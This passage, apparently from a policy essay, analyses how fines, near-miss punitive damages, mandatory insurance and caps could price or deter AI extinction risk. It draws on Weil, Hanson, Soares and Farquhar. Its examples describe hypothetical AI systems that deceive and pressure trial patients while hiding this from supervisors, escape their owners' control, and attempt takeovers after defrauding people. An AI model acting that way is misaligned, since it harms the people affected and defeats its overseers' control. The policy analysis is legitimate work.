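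Prison is the fallback for people who cannot pay the fine. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests that convicted engineers could work remotely from jail to pay off their fines, which seems odd because their crime was dangerous work on computers. Prison does threaten employees who have little money to lose, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that it can make sense once a fine has taken everything an offender has. But prison sentences also have a maximum. If a 1-in-100,000 risk already brings life imprisonment, the sentence can't be increased for a 1-in-1,000 risk.

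### Errors in the probability

The fine is proportional to the estimated probability, so a tenfold error in the estimate makes the fine ten times too large or too small. Suppose the true risk is one in a million, which makes the expected harm $82 billion, and every company can afford to pay the fine. If the court puts the risk at one in 100,000, the expected fine is $820 billion, and a company will abandon a project worth $200 billion that should have gone ahead. If the court puts the risk at one in ten million, the expected fine is only $8.2 billion, and a company will go ahead with a project worth $20 billion even though the expected harm is greater than that.

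Real disagreements are much wider than that. The Brookhaven panel's bounds on the risk from its particle collider ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on which collisions on the Moon it counted. With today's population, and before adjusting for the chance of detection, those bounds would give fines of $1.6 million and $820 billion. To choose between them, a court would have to rule on a question in nuclear physics.

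Mistakes about guilt weaken the fine as well. Acquitting guilty people reduces deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell show that convicting innocent people reduces it just as much, because obeying the law then saves less money. If courts wrongly acquit 20% of guilty defendants and wrongly convict 10% of innocent ones, the fine has only 70% of its intended effect. To compensate, the $820 billion fine would have to rise to about $1.2 trillion. Wrongful convictions are a particular danger when the reward is large and hunters can accuse anyone who writes software.

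### Benefits that go to other people

The standard formula works only if the offender receives all the benefit of the act. That is roughly true of dumping waste, but research often benefits the public more than the people who do it.

Suppose an experiment with a one-in-a-million risk would bring the world $100 billion, of which the company running it would keep only $20 billion. The expected harm is $82 billion, so the experiment has a net benefit of $18 billion and is worth doing. But the company cancels it because the expected fine of $82 billion exceeds its own $20 billion gain. To get the right decision, the government would have to credit the company with the $80 billion that goes to everyone else, leaving a charge of $2 billion.

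Keith Hylton and Haizhen Lin reach a similar conclusion about monopolies. Sokol (2013) summarises their model in *Innovation and Optimal Punishment, with Antitrust Applications*. The model allows for investments that benefit others, so a penalty equal to the harm is not right as a general rule, and the best policy may even be to reward the firm.

Subtracting the benefits makes the fine harder to calculate, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate those benefits. It also removes one of the formula's main attractions, that the government needs to know only the harm. Leaving the benefits out is simpler, but the fine will then stop some research that would have done more good than harm.

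### A fine that only has to exceed the gain

Extinction Bounties argues that a fine far below the expected harm, such as $1 million, would deter the people capable of building frontier AI. They have many other well-paid careers open to them, so they are unlikely to risk a $1 million fine just because it is far less than the expected harm of $82 billion.

This amounts to an older rule, also from Bentham, that a punishment should outweigh what the offender gains. Allowing for detection:

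fine > gain ÷ chance of being caught

The fine no longer depends on the probability of extinction, so errors in that estimate can't affect its size. But a single fine of $1 million may be too small to deter an engineer. At a 10% chance of detection, it costs $100,000 on average, so an engineer who earns $300,000 more from frontier AI than from any other job would still gain $200,000 on average.

The site therefore lets hunters claim again if the work continues, in the extreme case for every person and every day. A laboratory with 1,000 staff, fined $1 million per person per day, would owe $1 billion a day. At that rate, a company worth $500 billion would run out of money in 500 days. Even if hunters could prove the work took place on only one day in ten, the company would owe $36.5 billion a year.

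The main objection to a fine based on the offender's gain is that it leaves little room for error. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993), an act brings the offender $1,000, but the court estimates the gain at $950 and fines that amount. The offender goes ahead because he still keeps $50, whether the act does $2,000 of harm or $200,000. A fine based on harm would still stop the worst acts even if the court's estimate of the harm were badly wrong.

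They test this with a million imaginary people, whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. If the court can be wrong by up to $1 about the gain and up to $25 about the harm, fines based on harm lose 4% of the best possible result, and fines based on gain lose 35%.

That comparison is less favourable to harm-based fines when the harm is extinction. An error of $25 on a scale of $100 is modest, but the bounds on the collider's risk differed by a factor of 500,000. A government can also guard against underestimating the gain by setting the fine well above its estimate. US racketeering law, for example, allows fines of up to twice an offender's gross profits. If the fine is ten times the estimated gain, after allowing for the chance of detection, the offence is profitable only if the true gain is more than ten times the estimate.

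Basing the fine on gain doesn't solve the problem of companies that can't pay. With a 10% chance of detection, a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of at most $50 billion. If it hopes to make more than that from a powerful AI system, no fine will deter it. Repeated fines help mainly because continuing the work gives hunters more chances to catch the company. They also threaten individual employees, who usually have much less to gain than the company.

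The $1 million fine has no marginal deterrence either. A laboratory pays the same for each day of work whether the risk that day is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. This hardly matters if the fine stops everyone, but it gives any laboratory that carries on no reason to be careful.

### Charging for an activity or stopping it

Setting the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection puts a price on an activity and leaves people free to pay it, while setting the fine above the gain is meant to stop the activity. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, calls a payment for doing something the law permits a "price" and a penalty for doing something it forbids a "sanction".

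Pricing an activity is most efficient when the costs of complying vary widely from person to person, according to Living Economics, an economics website that summarises Cooter's argument. A sanction instead makes an offender's costs jump as soon as they break the law. Most people therefore obey the law, so setting the legal limit in the right place matters more than the exact size of the penalty.

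A fine meant to deter something can make it more common. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* describes a group of day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose significantly, and it didn't fall again after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have taken the fine as the price of extra childcare. A laboratory might likewise treat a modest fine for extinction risk as a licence fee, although it would be unlikely to see a fine that could bankrupt it within two years that way.

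Becker generally favoured charging offenders for the harm they do. But he accepted that where the harm always exceeds the gain and enforcement costs nothing, the penalty should be high enough to eliminate the offence. Richard Posner, who calculated the cost of a collider disaster, argued that criminal penalties should deter completely. In *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law*, Hylton (2005) reconciles the two approaches with a model of when each is right. One of his tests compares the cost of bargaining over a right with the cost of enforcing it.

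A fine for risking extinction is most useful when the risk is tiny and the benefits vary. For a one-in-a-billion risk, the fine would be $82 million, which some research projects could justify and some laboratories could pay. For a 1-in-1,000 risk, it would be $82 trillion. Very few projects could be worth that much expected harm, and no company could pay the fine, so stopping the activity makes more sense than charging for it.

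Extinction Bounties proposes a $1 million fine to stop the training of new frontier models. The fine could enforce a decision to stop, but it can't show that the decision is right. That requires comparing the expected harm of the whole activity with its benefits, and economists disagree about the answer. So the case for having a fine still depends on the probability of extinction, even though the size of the fine doesn't.

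### What the US Constitution allows

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash that was lawfully his but that he had not reported. The government wanted to take all of it, but the Supreme Court ruled that this would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of his failure to report it. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the court confirmed that the clause also applies to the states.

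There is a fair argument that a fine equal to the expected harm passes this test, because it is proportional to the harm by design. Dividing it by the chance of detection is harder to defend, because at 10% detection, nine-tenths of the $820 billion makes up for offenders who were not caught. The company could also point out that no one has been hurt. But courts give legislatures much freedom to decide how serious an offence is, and few offences are more serious than endangering everyone alive.

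The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, or whether a fine can be excessive simply because the offender can't afford it. If ability to pay counts, a fine that takes a company's entire value would be especially vulnerable to challenge.

Criminal fines face a further obstacle, because a jury, not the judge, must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. The court set out this rule in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), where a company had stored mercury without a permit and the law set a maximum fine of $50,000 for each day of violation. The jury therefore had to find the number of days, and it would have to do the same for a daily extinction fine. If the maximum depended on the probability of extinction, the jury would have to find that probability beyond reasonable doubt. A civil penalty or a fixed amount set by the legislature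 would avoid this requirement.

### Penalties in current AI laws

Existing laws on frontier AI set penalties far below the expected harm of even a very small extinction risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

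The last column of the table gives the extinction risk whose expected harm equals each penalty.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 1 in 82 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 1 in 82 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 1 in 27 billion |
| EU AI Act, company with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 1 in 55 million |

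Companies are often fined less than the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that fines on US corporations average 33% of the harm. A $1 million penalty is a much smaller share of the expected harm from a one-in-a-million extinction risk, about 0.001%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these laws, because they mostly punish failures to publish or report rather than the risk itself. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California can also fine a developer for misleading statements about catastrophic risk or for breaking its own published framework. But a developer could honestly disclose a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, follow its framework, and owe nothing under California's law, SB 53. The EU goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but its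 maximum fine depends on the company's turnover and is the same whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

For an offence such as failing to file a report, it is more useful to compare the fine with what the company gains by keeping quiet. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. That may be enough to get a routine document published on time, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to report an incident that could lose it a large contract or delay a new model. Hiding the incident also makes regulators less likely to discover the danger, which weakens any other penalty that depends on discovering it.

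## Charging for the risk before the disaster

Nobody can sue after human extinction, so any payment for the risk has to come earlier. Ordinary liability insurance doesn't solve the problem, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction and would sell the cover for almost nothing. One option is to fine the dangerous act, but a court then has to judge the risk before anything has gone wrong. The alternatives are to wait for a smaller accident that shows how bad things could have been and charge for the risk then, or to collect the money when the work begins.

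### Suing over a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes to collect the money through lawsuits over smaller accidents. When a company injures someone, a court normally awards compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. Weil would add punitive damages if the accident was a near miss, meaning it showed that a far larger harm could have happened.

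His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A system with bigger ambitions might have stayed hidden until it could do much more damage. Suppose the court finds that deploying this one carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

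0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Shared among 100 plaintiffs, that is $20 million each, on top of the $100,000.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | In the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for | $2 billion |
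| CP | This plaintiff's own harm | $100,000 |
| CT | All the harm that a court could make the company pay for | $10 million |
| EP | How strongly preventing this kind of injury also reduces the uninsurable risk | 1 |
| EA | The average of EP over all the injuries | 1 |

EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they lower that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

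Suppose 50 of the patients fell ill because the system deceived them (EP = 1) and 50 because it mixed up two doses (EP = 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so each deceived patient gets about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it goes to the patients whose cases reveal the dangerous behaviour.

The catastrophe in this example is much smaller than extinction, since $1 trillion is only 100,000 deaths at $10 million a life. A 0.2% chance of extinction would come to $164 trillion, or $1.64 trillion per plaintiff. Weil says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that the largest liability policies currently cover around $10 billion. A policy of that size could cover punitive damages for an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 8 million, and the company would need its own money to cover the rest if the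 risk were higher.

### When near misses are rare

The clinical-trial calculation starts from an accident that has already happened. Before deploying the system, the company doesn't know whether there will be one. If a near miss happens only one time in ten, and the company otherwise pays nothing, an award of $2 billion means an expected payment of

10% × $2 billion = $200 million

which is a tenth of the harm it risks.

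The formula corrects for this if CT is the total *expected* payable harm, which is how Weil defines it. With a 10% chance of a near miss, CT is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each plaintiff's share then rises from a hundredth of N to a tenth, the awards total $20 billion, and the company's expected payment returns to $2 billion. But when Weil explains how to estimate CT, he describes it as the payable harm the system has actually done. His clinical-trial figures also use actual harm, and calculated that way, the formula doesn't correct for rare near misses.

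| Chance of a near miss | Expected payment if CT is the actual harm | Total awards if CT is the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $20 million | $200 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | $2 trillion |

The corrected version works like dividing a fine by the chance of detection, and it is soon limited in the same way by what the company can pay. A company worth $500 billion can't pay $2 trillion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 1,000, the company's expected payment is at most $500 million, though it creates $2 billion of expected harm.

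Weil accepts that liability works poorly if companies and their insurers can be confident that near misses won't happen. But he thinks it can work without many of them, because a company that expects to pay for any near miss will take care even if none occurs.

### What US courts allow

Plaintiffs first have to show that the company is liable. Under the usual standard, negligence, they must point to a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. That is hard when nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Weil therefore wants strict liability, which applies without any proof of carelessness. US law already uses it for activities classed as "abnormally dangerous". Weil's examples, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He thinks courts could reasonably add the training and deployment of some AI systems, but doesn't expect them to do so on their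 own.

Punitive damages are harder to get. They normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court also limits their size under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million of compensatory damages, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial plaintiffs would receive 200 times their compensatory damages. A limit of nine times would give them $900,000 each, or $90 million in total, which is less than 5% of the $2 billion.

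An earlier case helps him more. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), a company had made a bad-faith claim to someone else's oil and gas rights. The actual damages were only $19,000, but the Supreme Court let a $10 million punitive award stand. The lead opinion cited the millions of dollars the victim could have lost if the scheme had worked. A near miss is similar in that the harm was small only because things turned out well.

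But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits what a jury can do with that argument. A jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Almost all of Weil's $2 billion is potential harm to people other than the plaintiff, whose share would be 24 cents if the sum were divided equally among everyone alive.

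The plaintiffs would have a better argument if the possible catastrophe were extinction. Each could have lost a life worth $10 million, so $20 million is only twice the potential harm. The company would reply that, at a 0.2% risk, each plaintiff's expected loss was $20,000.

Weil replies that some precedents do support high ratios, and that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone doesn't deter enough. On AXRP, he says he wouldn't count on judges to accept this. State legislatures could drop the malice requirement by statute, which he thinks might also satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. That seems right about notice, but a statute wouldn't obviously get around *Philip Morris*, which concerns whose harm counts. A state could avoid that problem by collecting the money itself, but that would turn the payment back into a fine.

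Someone who can expect a $20 million award for a $100,000 injury also has little reason to avoid being injured. A legislature could reduce this problem by sending most of the punitive damages to someone other than the victim. The company would pay the same amount, so the deterrent would be just as strong.

### Asking a jury for the probability

The jury has to estimate N, which includes the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In the clinical-trial case, the plaintiffs' expert might say 0.2% and the company's expert one in a million. Those estimates give $20 million and $10,000 per plaintiff.

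Weil would have the jury ask what a reasonable person, knowing what the company knew or should have known, would have estimated N to be when the company deployed the system. He suggests that specialists test the system for particular routes to disaster. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system could cause a disaster that way and the chance that it would if it could. Multiplying the two chances by the harm and adding up the results for all the routes gives a lower bound on N, because the specialists may have missed some routes.

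He gives two answers to doubts about juries. The first is that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger. The second is that a regulator has to make that estimate earlier, before a particular system has failed. The second point is fair, but his own rule limits its force, because the jury must estimate the risk as it appeared at deployment. The accident can help experts decide which routes to disaster to examine, but they aren't supposed to raise the probability because of it.

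He also answers that juries can be wrong as long as they aren't biased, because companies respond to the average award they expect. That works only if the company can pay the highest awards. Suppose half of all juries would award $200 million and half $3.8 billion, an average of $2 billion. A company worth $2 billion would lose either $200 million or its full $2 billion, so its average loss would be only $1.1 billion.

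### Preventing the near miss but not the disaster

A company can lower its expected payments by making near misses rarer, even if the larger danger stays the same. For example, it might train a system to stop the small deceptions that patients notice, without making the system less likely to attempt something catastrophic. If CT is the actual harm, reducing the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5% saves the company $100 million, while the public still bears $2 billion of expected harm. If CT is the expected harm, halving the chance doubles the award, so the company saves nothing. In that case, it gains only if it eliminates near misses or makes them so rare that it couldn't pay the award.

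In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential problem but replies that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity, so that companies pay most for the injuries whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. This gives a company good reasons to fix deception before dosing errors. But elasticity affects only the awards in cases that reach a court, so it can't help if the company has prevented all such cases.

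The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises the related worry that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thinks there would probably be cases in between. A system might care only about finishing one task and not mind being caught afterwards, or it might try to take over and fail, perhaps after defrauding people to gain resources. He concedes that some dangers may produce no near misses, and that those would need a different policy.

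### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson, who also devised the fine-insured bounty, proposed extra damages for near misses before Weil did. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson argues that for every disaster like this there should be many similar cases that stop short of it. He suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages of

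D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the victims' harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. N here counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The system must have been improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control or stealing property, or its owners must have monitored it negligently.

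In the clinical trial, H is $10 million. The system was an agent, it deceived people, and its owners arguably monitored it badly, so N is 3. If the jury decides that it also worked on a wide range of tasks, N is 4. With M set at $1 million:

| F | Damages with three conditions | With four | With all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $88 million | $176 million | $2.8 billion |
| 5 | $1.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $4.3 trillion |
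| 10 | $11 billion | $110 billion | $1,100 trillion |

Hanson wanted a policy that people could accept whatever they thought of the danger. It should do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low, leaving only the values of M and F to argue about. But the choice of F matters as much as the probability of extinction does in other schemes. Someone who thinks foom is very unlikely will want an F close to 1, while someone who expects it will want a high F.

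The formula gives juries an easier question, since they only have to count conditions. Weil doubts that it would be so simple, because several of the conditions are matters of degree. With an F of 10, deciding whether a system that was "sort of" improving itself met the condition would change the damages tenfold. He also sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. Still, he would welcome a better formula of this type if a legislature adopted it, because companies could then predict what they would owe.

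Hanson added in 2024 that the victims should receive only part of the money, and that the rest should be spread much more widely.

### Paying everyone in advance

The AI researcher Nate Soares has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer would pay everyone whose life it puts at risk before going ahead. No accident or lawsuit would be needed. He compares this to billing an airline for the tiny chance that one of its planes will crash into your house. The scheme works more like buying permission than buying insurance, because the developer pays before any loss and nobody makes a claim afterward.

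One commenter worked out a rough price. He took the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, valued the world at 20 years of its output, and spread the cost over 77 annual payments. With world output at about $100 trillion:

0.38% × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $100 billion a year

That is about $12 a year for each person alive. As the commenter noted, this figure leaves out the value of people's lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, the same risk comes to $312 trillion, or about $4 trillion a year, and each person would receive nearly $500 a year.

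He also pointed out a loophole. A company that planned to keep 10% of the universe after building a superintelligent AI could offer to keep only 9%. On paper, the extra 1% would be worth far more than $100 billion, so the company could count it as payment and go on as before. But if the rules barred such promises, a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia could become unaffordable.

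Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he hadn't meant it as a workable policy. He was arguing for the principle that someone who risks other people's lives and property without being able to pay for the risk is committing an indirect form of theft. His reply preserves the principle but doesn't settle what the price should be. A price based on real consent might not exist, because some people would refuse any sum.

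Charging every developer in advance means that near misses don't go uncharged, but somebody has to estimate the risk before the system has done anything. Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax but thinks a tax is a poor fit for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He adds that if regulators could measure the danger at the start, they could simply decide whether to allow the model.

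### Insuring dangerous laboratories

Biologists had a similar argument after 2012, when research groups published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The US government paused funding for such work and commissioned a study, which quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. To address this, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, suggest that an independent body or an insurer estimate the expected harm from an experiment, and that the laboratory include that sum in its grant application as a cost of the project. Scientists would then judge the likely benefits as they do for any other grant, but against the full cost to society.

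Farquhar and colleagues don't calculate a premium, but published estimates of the risk suggest how large it might be. The public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does this work, with a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. At the higher probability, one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths a year. At $10 million a life, it would owe $20 billion to $14 trillion a year, which no research grant could cover. Their lowest figures still give $2 billion a year. Other scientists have disputed such estimates.

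Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, favours allowing this research only if private insurers will cover it. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a global pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that paying for the full harm would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

Their proposal therefore includes a limit on liability. In an earlier version, Cotton-Barratt suggested the limit might be in the billions of dollars. The table shows the yearly premium for a $10 billion limit, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, for a laboratory whose accident would kill at least 2 million people.

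| Chance of a pandemic each year | Premium | Expected harm, at 2 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $20 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 million | $2 billion |

The premium is only 1/2,000 of the expected harm, but it still gives laboratories a financial incentive to prevent accidents. A laboratory that makes an accident ten times less likely saves $9 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of equipment and training. A company facing a fine larger than everything it owns has no such incentive. But the premium doesn't reward a laboratory for switching to a less deadly virus, because an accident with either virus would exceed the $10 billion limit.

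Liability would also have to be strict. When foot-and-mouth virus escaped through badly maintained drains from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England in 2007, the authorities couldn't recover damages because they couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. An earlier outbreak of the disease, in 2001, had cost £8 billion.

Insurance is a poor way to deal with deliberate misuse. If terrorists used a published paper to make a virus, victims would struggle to prove that its authors were liable. As an alternative, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a government body estimate the risk and charge the laboratory directly, which would cover misuse as well as accidents. But the body wouldn't lose money if its estimate were wrong, so interested parties could influence it more easily than an insurer. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*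 (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) also leaves open whether one country should keep the money when the danger is to the whole world.

Both versions of the proposal treat near misses almost the opposite way from Weil. A laboratory whose premium rises whenever it reports an accident will report fewer accidents, and other laboratories will learn less. So Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums in response to such reports. Weil's awards need an injured person who sues, so they don't depend on the company reporting anything. But an AI company facing a $2 billion award would have even more reason than a laboratory to keep quiet about a failure nobody else had noticed.

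### The nuclear industry's limit

The United States has had compulsory insurance with limited liability for nuclear plants since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because insurers would not cover the full risk of an accident. Plant operators are strictly liable and must buy as much insurance as the market will sell them. If an accident costs more than their insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which Farquhar and colleagues put at more than $10 billion in 2017. The operators owe nothing beyond their liability limit.

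They also don't have to set the pool's money aside in advance. A very bad accident could therefore leave the whole industry owing a large sum just when it was least able to pay. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer source of money. Investors in these bonds put up the money beforehand and lose it if the disaster happens.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a system like nuclear energy's for AI developers, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. The developer alone would be liable to third parties, so its suppliers and customers wouldn't have to insure the same risk. Trout would include events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, so insurers would have claims to pay before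 one happens. He expects them to monitor developers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter rules. For losses too large to insure, though still short of extinction, Trout notes that governments have traditionally been the insurer of last resort, as the United States is for terrorism.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because it caps liability. With a $10 billion cap, a developer that creates a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected liability of only $20 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. He takes no position on whether it suits nuclear power, where regulators at least know how to make plants safe. Nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for advanced AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest disasters too.

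The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a company's wealth and insurance limit what it can pay, however much it owes. In the clinical-trial case, Weil's approach could still collect the full $2 billion through a near-miss award, which a well-insured developer could afford. Trout's system could collect it too if the law charged developers for the harm a near miss might have done, up to the limit. An $82 billion award for a one-in-a-million extinction risk would be far above a $10 billion limit, but a company worth $500 billion could pay it.

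Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as a model gains dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or showed that it had enough money of its own. This would matter most for developers who don't believe in the danger, because they would still have to convince a cautious insurer. Farquhar and colleagues mention the risk of a "winner's curse", in which the insurer that most underestimates the danger offers the lowest price and wins the business, though they expect experienced insurers to allow for this.

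The law would have to change for insurance to cover Weil's awards, because California, New York and some other states don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Those bans are meant to make the company itself bear the punishment, but Weil intends the awards as the price of a risk.

### Proposals and policies in 2025 and 2026

Several of these ideas have appeared in more recent policy work. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI system, even if the developer had taken reasonable care. Weil was still presenting his full proposal in February 2026 at a talk listed by Harvard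 College (2026).

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but insurers are adding more exclusions as those losses grow, and catastrophic risks are a separate problem. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers reluctant to cover a chatbot's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to voluntarily sell a $10 billion policy against a near miss.

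A government could make developers buy insurance, but it would first have to define what the policy pays for. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that people could dispute what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover there should be for incidents of different severity. If the definition requires an injury, the policy won't pay for a failed takeover that hurt nobody. If it includes everything that might have led to a catastrophe, the insurer and the developer will still have to argue about how likely the catastrophe was.

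## Choosing a limit or a ban instead of a price

Fines, damages and insurance premiums all leave a developer free to go ahead if it can pay. A government can also cap a dangerous activity or forbid it. A government that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result with a price or a cap. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out which does better when the government has to guess them.

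### How fast the harm rises

A price lets firms decide how much of an activity to do. If the government has misjudged what the activity is worth to them, they will do more or less of it than intended. A cap fixes the amount, but firms may then miss some work worth doing or do some that is not worth doing.

Suppose laboratories want to run experiments that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, or $82 billion of expected harm. The government estimates that the tenth experiment in a year is worth $82 billion to the laboratories, and that each experiment is worth $1 billion less than the one before. But these estimates of worth are either all $4 billion too high or all $4 billion too low, and the government doesn't know which. It can charge $82 billion per experiment or cap the number at ten a year. With the charge, the laboratories run 14 experiments if the estimates are too low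 and 6 if they are too high.

The table shows each policy's average loss compared with the ideal number of experiments. The tenth experiment does $82 billion of harm in every row.

| Harm from each further experiment | Loss with the charge | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $82 billion | $0 | $8 billion |
| Rises by $1 billion each time | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Rises by $8 billion each time | $57 billion | $0.9 billion |

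Weitzman's general formula, which holds for fairly small errors, is

advantage of the price = s² × (g − h) ÷ 2g²

where s is the typical size of the government's error, g is how fast the firms' gain from one more experiment falls, and h is how fast the harm rises. A cap is better whenever h is greater than g.

This makes it hard to use the $82 billion figure to argue for a cap. In an expected-value calculation, each extra one-in-a-million risk adds nearly the same harm as the one before, so h is close to zero and the formula favours a price.

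The case for a cap is stronger if the danger rises suddenly at some threshold. A virus dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average, but it can spread around the world if each infects 1.1. An AI system just capable enough to escape its owners' control might be at a similar threshold. But if nobody knows where the threshold is, the *expected* harm rises more gradually, and the advantage of a cap shrinks.

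Weitzman also thought that prices could go disastrously wrong in more situations than caps could. If each further experiment were worth only $0.1 billion less to the laboratories than the one before, the same $4 billion mistake could lead them to run 50 experiments instead of 10. Prices have an advantage when many firms have different costs, but this advantage is probably small here because only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, and they use similar methods.

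The government still has to estimate the risk to set a cap, because choosing the right cap takes the same information as choosing the right price. But a cap may be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check how much computing power a company used to train a model far more easily than they can estimate how likely the model is to kill everyone.

### Safety rules and lawsuits

Governments face a related choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability, which applies afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between them, which the table applies to extinction.

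| Consideration | Extinction risk from a new technology | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Developers know their own systems best | Liability |
| Whether the developer could pay for the harm | No company could | Rules |
| Whether anyone would sue | Nobody would be left to | Rules |
| Administrative costs | Inspectors must check everyone, while courts hear only cases that arise | Usually liability |

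The two considerations that favour rules matter most here. A developer's better knowledge does little to help the public if the developer has no financial reason to act on it.

Gabriel Weil proposes near-miss damages to supply that reason. He also argues that rules are good at making companies adopt existing safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones. He thinks the only rule that could ensure safety is a global ban on models above some level of capability. If he is right, that strengthens the case for both a ban and liability.

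*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and some offenders escape lawsuits or can't pay. Weil himself accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary, for example to protect AI models from theft by foreign governments.

### Limits for nuclear reactors

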